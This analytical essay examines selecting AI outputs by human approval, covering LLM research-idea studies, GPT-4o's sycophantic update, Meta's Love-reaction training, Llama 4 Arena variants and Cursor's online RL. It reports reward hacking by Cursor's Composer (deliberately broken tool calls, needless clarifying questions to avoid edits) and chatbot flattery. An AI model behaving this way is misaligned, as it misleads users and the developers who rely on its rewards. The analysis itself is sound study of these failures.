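Participants also have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* addresses this limit by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, which could include people who would never have time for three weekly sessions. But if the representatives also rank and criticize the statements, people react directly only when they check their representative's work, and the process again relies on a model's prediction of what they would have said.

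## Picking research ideas from a pool already ranked by predicted approval

Research ideas can be tested by carrying them out, whereas no later test shows whether a group chose well when it endorsed a political statement. In two linked studies at Stanford University, experts scored written ideas from AI and from humans, and researchers then turned 43 of those ideas into finished projects.

### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

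In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. All the ideas were new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as reducing false statements or writing better code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic. The researchers listed the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt and told it not to repeat them.

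The model still repeated earlier ideas. The researchers discarded any idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left only about 200 of the 4,000, or 5%. New ideas became rarer as the run continued, until the number of distinct ideas leveled off. Even 200 may be an overcount. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask a model to consider several answers at once, but their similarity was 0.77, so they counted as two ideas.

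The same model expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals and ranked them. Si and colleagues had chosen it after testing several models on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference with public reviews. They rewrote the papers as proposals and paired accepted ones with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs and GPT-4o in 61.1%. They therefore selected the ranker for how well it predicted reviewers' approval, not experimental results.

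The model ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament. In each round, it compared proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it preferred. With 200 proposals, only about six would win all five rounds.

### What the researcher's pick added

The study compared three sets of 49 ideas with the same mix of topics. One set came from the top of the ranker's list. For another, the study's first author ignored the ranker and chose the best ideas from the pool by hand. For the third, 49 human experts each wrote one idea within ten days. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

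| Average score per idea, out of 10 | Human ideas | Ranker's top AI ideas | Researcher's picks from the AI pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty, whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point. The ranker's ideas did not score significantly higher than the human ideas overall by any of these methods. The researcher's picks did by two of them, and fell just short of significance when each idea was one data point (p = 0.06).

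The ranker also picked 17 of the researcher's 49 ideas, according to the paper's text, although its breakdown by topic adds up to 18. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about two ideas, so the researcher and the ranker agreed much more than they would by chance, but they still disagreed about most of the shortlist.

The researcher's picks scored 0.49 points higher overall than the ranker's. Ideas that both picked count equally in both averages, so this difference comes entirely from the other 32, where the researcher's picks must have averaged about 0.75 points higher. Si and colleagues did not test this difference. Judging from the published spread of scores, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, but the result is less convincing because it is the largest of the five differences in the table.

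Having a person choose again from the ranked ideas therefore probably did raise reviewers' approval. This doesn't yet show that the person chose better ideas, because that person belonged to the same research community as the reviewers and may have liked the same things.

The ranker did much worse on these proposals than on the conference papers. When Si and colleagues took the ideas that reviewers had scored in the top and bottom quarters, the ranker placed only 53.3% in the correct half. One likely reason is that many of these ideas had already ranked highest in its tournament, leaving few differences it could detect. But GPT-4o, which was not used in the tournament, did no better than 50%. By the same measure, reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of full ICLR papers on language models.

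Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore win approval even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out as written.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. The researchers could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

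| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas started with significantly higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly further and finished lower on all four. These final differences were not significant when each idea counted as one data point. When each review counted as one data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty, but this analysis treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent evidence. The study firmly establishes that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse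 than the human ideas.

The first reviewers' scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after people carried out the ideas was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Both estimates are rough. With 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for those could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. People also carried out only AI ideas that had already made a shortlist, and a score that separates good ideas from bad across a whole pool can look useless among the best few percent.

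Si and colleagues describe the AI ideas in this second study only as the work of their language model system and don't say whether the ranker or the researcher selected them. The earlier scores suggest that many were the researcher's picks. The 24 ideas had averaged 5.38 overall, close to the researcher's picks (5.32) and well above the ranker's (4.83). Their average novelty score of 5.78 also matches the researcher's picks. But their average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness is well above that of either set, so they were not a typical sample of either.

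### How much selection could explain

The AI ideas came from the top of a large pool, while each expert wrote one idea. Most experts thought of theirs during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The winner's curse should therefore affect the AI ideas much more.

The WebGPT example, in which value and error vary equally, suggests how large this effect could be. On average, seven ideas per topic made each AI shortlist. Under the example's assumptions, choosing the top seven of 200 ideas by approval raises both average value and average error by about 1.6. If carrying out the ideas exposes the error, their scores fall by about 1.6 on average. The score of an expert's single, unselected idea would not fall on average. The AI ideas' scores could therefore fall further than the human ideas' scores even if the AI ideas had no special flaws.

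This requires the reviewers to share the selector's errors, because the scores that fell came from reviewers who had no part in the selection. If the ranker had overrated an idea for reasons that didn't impress the reviewers, their first scores would already have been low. The ranker's 53.3% accuracy suggests its rankings had little in common with the reviewers' preferences within this set of ideas. The researcher's picks did impress the reviewers, so the winner's curse is a better explanation if many of the 24 ideas were among those picks.

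Selection also doesn't explain why the AI ideas finished no higher than the human ones. In the example, the chosen ideas are still 1.6 points more valuable than the pool's average after the error is removed. For them to only match unselected human ideas, either the pool's average idea must be worse than the average human idea, or approval must be so weakly related to results that choosing by it raises only the error.

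Luck in the first reviews could have added to the difference. The 24 AI ideas had scored higher for expected effectiveness than either full AI set, while the 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for all human ideas. If generous or harsh reviewers caused these gaps, a new panel's scores would have been closer to the averages even without any experiments. This could explain at most 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the AI and human ideas' falls in effectiveness scores. For overall scores, it could explain about 0.2 to 0.6 of the 1.35-point difference, depending on which AI set the ideas came from.

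### Stricter reviews and real flaws

The first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some scored proposals as if it would. The second panel could see the results and commented much more often on missing comparisons, weak experiments and cost. Human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness but still lost 0.63 points overall, which suggests that the standard had become stricter for both groups. A stricter standard alone would lower both groups' scores equally, so it can explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores only if those ideas were weaker in the respects that the first reviewers had overlooked.

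In the first study, reviewers criticized AI proposals for vague methods, unrealistic assumptions and unsuitable datasets. During the second, one researcher found that a dataset named in an AI proposal did not exist. AI proposals also tended to include large human evaluations that were too expensive to run. One proposed having native speakers rate a model's answers, and a first-round reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal had a language model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings.

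Six of the AI projects replaced human evaluation in this way, but leaving them out did not shrink the gap. People spent fewer hours on AI ideas (94 compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code equally good and the work equally faithful to the original proposals, so poorer execution is not an obvious explanation either.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to attribute to failed experiments, because an idea does not become less original when it fails. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to existing work only when they saw the method in detail. They may also have marked disappointing projects down on everything, which would fit the correlation of 0.81 between changes in novelty scores and changes in overall scores.

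Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, give another example of how a written idea can mislead. In 26 pairs, a judge compared the version of an idea that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. Reading only the text, the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked, so the ten choices may not all have been mistakes, but only the versions that researchers had carried out had held up in experiments.

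### A study that could separate the causes

A clearer test would select human and AI ideas the same way. Researchers would carry out randomly chosen ideas from a human pool and an AI pool, along with the same ranker's top picks from each. If the winner's curse is the main cause, the top picks' scores should drop more than the random ideas' scores in both pools. If AI ideas have more hidden flaws, the scores of random AI ideas should also drop more than those of random human ideas.

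A new panel would score the written proposals again before the work began, to measure how much scores change without any experiments. To test the effect of different criteria, some reviewers could use the original form to score finished papers with the results removed.

This would be expensive. At the first study's rate of $300 per idea, 200 human ideas on one topic would cost $60,000. Each project in the second study cost about $2,700 in pay, before computing costs. A cheaper first step would be to carry out random ideas from the existing AI pool, which would at least show whether the ranker's or the researcher's choices were better than no selection.

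### Whether newer models offer more varied ideas

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models could read only literature from 2025 and earlier. The study's diversity score falls when proposals share parts, such as the problem, approach or research plan, with similar proposals from the same model.

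The diversity scores in the table are averages across four research areas, from a setup that assigned topics and let later agents read earlier proposals. In a separate blind review, experts rated a sample of the proposals and papers on how likely each was to succeed. Diversity and likelihood of success are both scored out of 100.

| Source | Released | Diversity of ideas | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
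| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 66 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 71 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 55 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | July 2026 | 76 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 69 | 47 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 81 | 48 |
| Human papers | 2026 | 86 | 71 |

K2 Horizon, the newest model, came closest to the human papers in variety, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ideas were less varied than those of either model from 2025. Assigning topics made a large difference, since K2 Horizon scored only 53 and Gemini scored 16 when the models chose their own. None of the six is among the strongest models of 2026, so these results don't show how varied the best models' ideas are.

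Zhong and colleagues enlarged some pools from 300 proposals to match the number of human papers, up to 17 times more, but this helped little, and the proposals still covered few of the ideas in those papers. Proposals that matched no paper scored lower for expected success than those that did (47 compared with 54), which suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

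However, the comparison of expected success favors the human papers because they report completed work, and failed projects seldom become papers. The reviewers also labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so the blinding was only partly effective.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that language models often propose the same kind of idea, one that connects separate lines of research. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of earlier work related to each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of research was the aim of 12.1% of the published papers and of 47% to 64% of the ideas, depending on the model. Turning on extended reasoning raised this share from 50% to 71% for a small Qwen model and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving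 the two models tested summaries of the full earlier papers instead of abstracts did not bring their mix of idea types any closer to that of the published papers. A researcher choosing among such ideas might see different subjects but the same kind of proposal each time.

### Predicting results instead of approval

If experts could foresee which ideas would work, they would add value even when choosing from a pool that a model had ranked for approval. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could predict which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 NLP pairs, each spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than guessing.

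The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. With so few pairs, part of this lead could be luck. On the full test of 1,585 pairs it reached 77%, while models without this training stayed near 50%. It was also right on 63.6% of pairs drawn from 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford project.

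This system learned to predict benchmark results, whereas the tournament's ranker learned to predict acceptance. A model that predicts acceptance can overrate exciting proposals that don't work, as reviewers do. A model trained on benchmark results is less likely to make that mistake, so it could serve as a second selector that corrects the first one's errors. But benchmark results measure only part of an idea's value, since a method can score well without teaching anyone much. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with the aim of shortlisting ideas before anyone runs an experiment.

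Real results can also replace predictions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically codes and tests a model's ideas for training language models. One version used evolutionary search, which builds new ideas from the results of earlier ones. Within ten rounds, it found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. Another version used reinforcement learning to reward the model for ideas that worked. The average idea improved, but the best ones did not, because the model converged on simple ideas. Replacing approval with results removed one source of error, but this version's higher average would not have helped a researcher looking for a single outstanding idea.

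## GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Cursor, released in the versions users preferred

Companies that build AI products also choose between whole versions of a model, often based on users' reactions. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version and leaves the rest with the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. The behavior of these thousands or millions of users helps decide which version everyone gets, though few of them know they are taking part in a choice.

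With so many people, individual whims largely cancel out, but mistakes that most people share remain. A company that trained the new version on users' reactions may already have selected for those mistakes in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

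OpenAI then had to choose a version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

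OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just begun rewarding the same kind of votes in training. The other measures were not independent of the votes, because someone who enjoys flattery may vote for it, prefer it to a plainer answer and return the next day. The tests could show that training had made ChatGPT more likable, but they were unlikely to show that some of the extra approval was undeserved.

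Frequent use is an especially doubtful sign that a chatbot benefits its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it does mean that a rise in daily use isn't proof that users are better off.

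OpenAI also had a check that could catch problems its other tests missed. Before each release, experienced staff talk with the new model and judge whether it behaves as intended. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that this hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it, so the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good scores and happy users, and it decided to release the update.

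The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

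The March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and that version was one of them. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so, as with the "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena, which one wins doesn't reveal a problem they share. If a company compares each update only with the one before, it can approve a series of small steps toward flattery without ever seeing a large change.

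OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat concerns about a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help if users eventually tire of flattery or suffer from acting on bad advice, but not much if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people return, since users of HH returned more often.

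### A reaction that served as both reward and test

OpenAI combined several changes in one update, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs data contributed. Meta ran a more controlled experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight of this reward relative to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

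| Version | Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it also measures approval, but from different people who were given different instructions. A company that looked only at hearts would have released the aggressive version, which had the lowest helpfulness score.

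People often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" remained twice as likely to get one, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would produce only about 2% more hearts, so most of the 28% increase must have come from elsewhere. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These changes are harder to classify as errors, because a kind word can help someone who is having a bad day.

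Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a small number of reactions, concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, changed the model's personality for all its users. Even with a million prompts per version, the baseline would have received only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. More users would narrow this range but would not reduce the tendency to reward goodbyes.

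Han and colleagues also checked how well the reward model predicted the results of live tests. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the Love rate among real users, so it accounted for about 90% of the variation in that rate between models. A company that already has such a prediction learns little from a live test that counts hearts, however many people take part. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They say the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

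### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Companies can also test versions on a public leaderboard before they release one. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the Maverick on Chatbot Arena was different from the one people could download. Meta's launch announcement advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version." LMArena, which runs the site, later described the Arena entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

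The customized version took second place on the leaderboard. The public version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which also cautions that models' scores often differ only marginally. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the customized version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis by LMArena, suggests why such answers might do well. Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of answers on the site, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The customized Maverick fell in the rankings when they adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emojis. Length had by far the largest coefficient in their statistical model. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative and close to zero, so the emojis themselves probably didn't win many votes.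 The analysis is observational, and cheerful or long answers may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically forbade customized entries and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental." But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks.

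### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants on the main site between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

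Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues describe this as a best-of-n strategy, with scores based on public votes. The published score is therefore subject to the winner's curse, because a variant may lead partly through luck in the votes.

If the variants' measured scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N has an expected score of

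average + c(N) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and c(N) is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The effect depends heavily on σ. In the study's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper says that 10 variants raise it by about 100. These figures imply a σ of about 27 and 65. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the simulation can't show which value, if either, fits Meta's variants.

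Part of the spread reflects real differences in how well the variants win votes, and the rest is luck. In Singh and colleagues' own tests on the site, the 95% confidence intervals were roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 variants therefore selects partly for luck.

| Real spread between variants | Apparent lead of the winner over the average | Real part | Luck |
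|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants really differ, the less of the winner's lead is luck. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that a 17-point gap is well within the range of chance, and the researchers argue that a company can therefore gain a few places without improving its model, by picking the higher-scoring copy. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the variants.

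Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 variants scored, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two Mavericks came from customizing the model, choosing the best of many variants, or luck.

### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that private testing inflates a score by only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high by chance, and the inflation would be smaller if the models differed. The response adds that this effect disappears as a released model collects new votes. LMArena also promised that if a company tested more than 10 models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh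 votes.

They also say that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. Willison was not satisfied by their point that the site publishes only the released model's score. He argues that companies have a strong incentive to optimize for the leaderboard if they can test dozens of models and hide the scores of those they don't release.

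Fresh votes remove the luck in the last column of the table, but not the part of the lead that comes from the model being better at winning votes. If a variant wins because people overrate long or cheerful answers, new voters will overrate them too. LMArena regards a gain in preference as a gain in quality. Its operators say that helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing," according to The Decoder. That is a fair position for a site meant to measure preference, but it assumes that approval and value are close enough to treat as the same.

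The site can influence training as well as selection, because companies receive prompts that visitors write. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 on a set of difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was slightly lower in the two copies trained on Arena data, at 64.4% and 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

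LMArena replies that 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge don't represent the site's live votes, so the experiment can't show how much a company would gain on the leaderboard. MMLU also measures something quite different from conversational ability, and a model could become more helpful without knowing more facts. Still, a company that trains on Arena data and then picks its best variant by Arena votes is in much the same position as OpenAI was with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

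### Cursor's 25% rule for code suggestions

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a single suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and write the code by hand.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

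0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. The average reward is 0.35 at a 60% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at 10%, so in the second case showing nothing is better. Other reward values set other thresholds. For example, 0.85 for an acceptance and −0.15 for a rejection would set it at 15%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. Under the simple version, a 40-line function with a 20% chance of acceptance would never appear, even if it would occasionally save the programmer an hour.

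After each training step, the developers need reactions to the latest model, because reactions to an older one no longer show exactly how to improve it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can release a new version and collect enough data for the next step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The training data therefore keeps up with changes in the model's behavior far more closely than it did with Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2.

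The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, the two models would compare as follows for every 1,000 suggestions the old one made.

| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
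| Old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New model | 790 | 303 | 487 |

In this example, programmers get as many suggestions they want as before and about 30% fewer that they don't. This is a benefit, since unwanted suggestions interrupt their work. The model can't have achieved this only by hiding suggestions that people sometimes accepted, because the number of accepted suggestions would then have fallen. Either nobody wanted the suggestions it stopped showing, or the remaining ones improved.

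These figures don't show that the accepted code was better or saved more time. Programmers might accept a suggestion and then rewrite it, or accept one with a bug they haven't noticed. The new model might also make smaller, safer suggestions, which people accept more readily but save less work. When the model shows nothing, Cursor doesn't learn whether the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion.

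### Composer, retrained on users' reactions every few hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests to catch any decline before the new version goes live. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

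| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Keeping an edit is better evidence of its value than a thumbs-up, because programmers benefit from removing bad code. But Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour of the suggested edit, and many bugs take longer to appear. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small changes are. The shorter wait could also have made users less likely to complain, even if the code was no better.

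Training also produced two tricks. The first involved Composer's tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never received a negative reward. The model began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Tab's reward shows why this worked. An attempt with a 10% chance of success gets −0.15 on average, so an action that always gets 0 is better. Cursor intentionally gave Tab a zero for showing nothing, to keep bad suggestions off the screen, but Composer's zero was an accident of how Cursor processed the data. The developers fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

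The other trick was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

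*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the command line during later training on simulated coding tasks. The team watches for such habits and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. It also evaluates models on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. CursorBench measures code quality as well as whether the program runs, so it can catch problems that don't show up in users' immediate reactions.

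The report is also relevant to whether training leaves users with anything to choose between. This training improved both Composer 2's average solution and the best of several solutions, whereas WebGPT's training brought no clear benefit once the best answer was chosen from many. One likely reason is that Composer 2's main reward depended on solving programming tasks, which can be solved in many ways. However, the result doesn't show how different Composer 2's solutions were.

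### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working software and complain when they don't get it, so each trick becomes "a bug report" that helps the developers improve the training. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

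Even their own examples meet that condition only in part. A broken tool call leaves the user's task undone, and the user's displeasure could have counted against it from the start, but Cursor's data processing discarded these cases. Once the company counted them, users' reactions discouraged the trick. The developers discovered the needless questions by tracking how often Composer edited code. One extra question probably seemed reasonable to most of the people who received it, and the problem was visible only in the total.

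The argument is weakest where users reward the flaw. Meta's chatbot got more hearts as it became more cheerful and less helpful, but Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations and counting words. GPT-4o's flattery did well in A/B tests, as the experiments on sycophantic chatbots would suggest. In both cases, users' measured reactions encouraged behavior the company later wanted to remove.

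Users eventually exposed GPT-4o's flattery through public complaints that the A/B tests had not captured. People who post about a problem can describe it and persuade others to look for it, whereas a test adds up separate reactions from people who may never have thought about the problem. But the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and many others liked the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some paying customers objected, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. According to OpenAI (2026), these customers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model.

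OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes part of the anger to the newer model's colder personality. Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it had also caused some users harm they did not want. These may be different people, in which case one default model can't suit both groups, or the same people at different times, in which case the harm wouldn't show up in their votes or in whether they returned the next day.

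Users are better protected in programming than in conversation, because they rarely like software that doesn't run. But this protects them only from failures they notice while the system is still collecting their reactions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programmers who had ten minutes and could run the code still approved many faulty programs. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and users to judge finished results instead of single edits. Feedback would then be less frequent but reflect more of what the code does.
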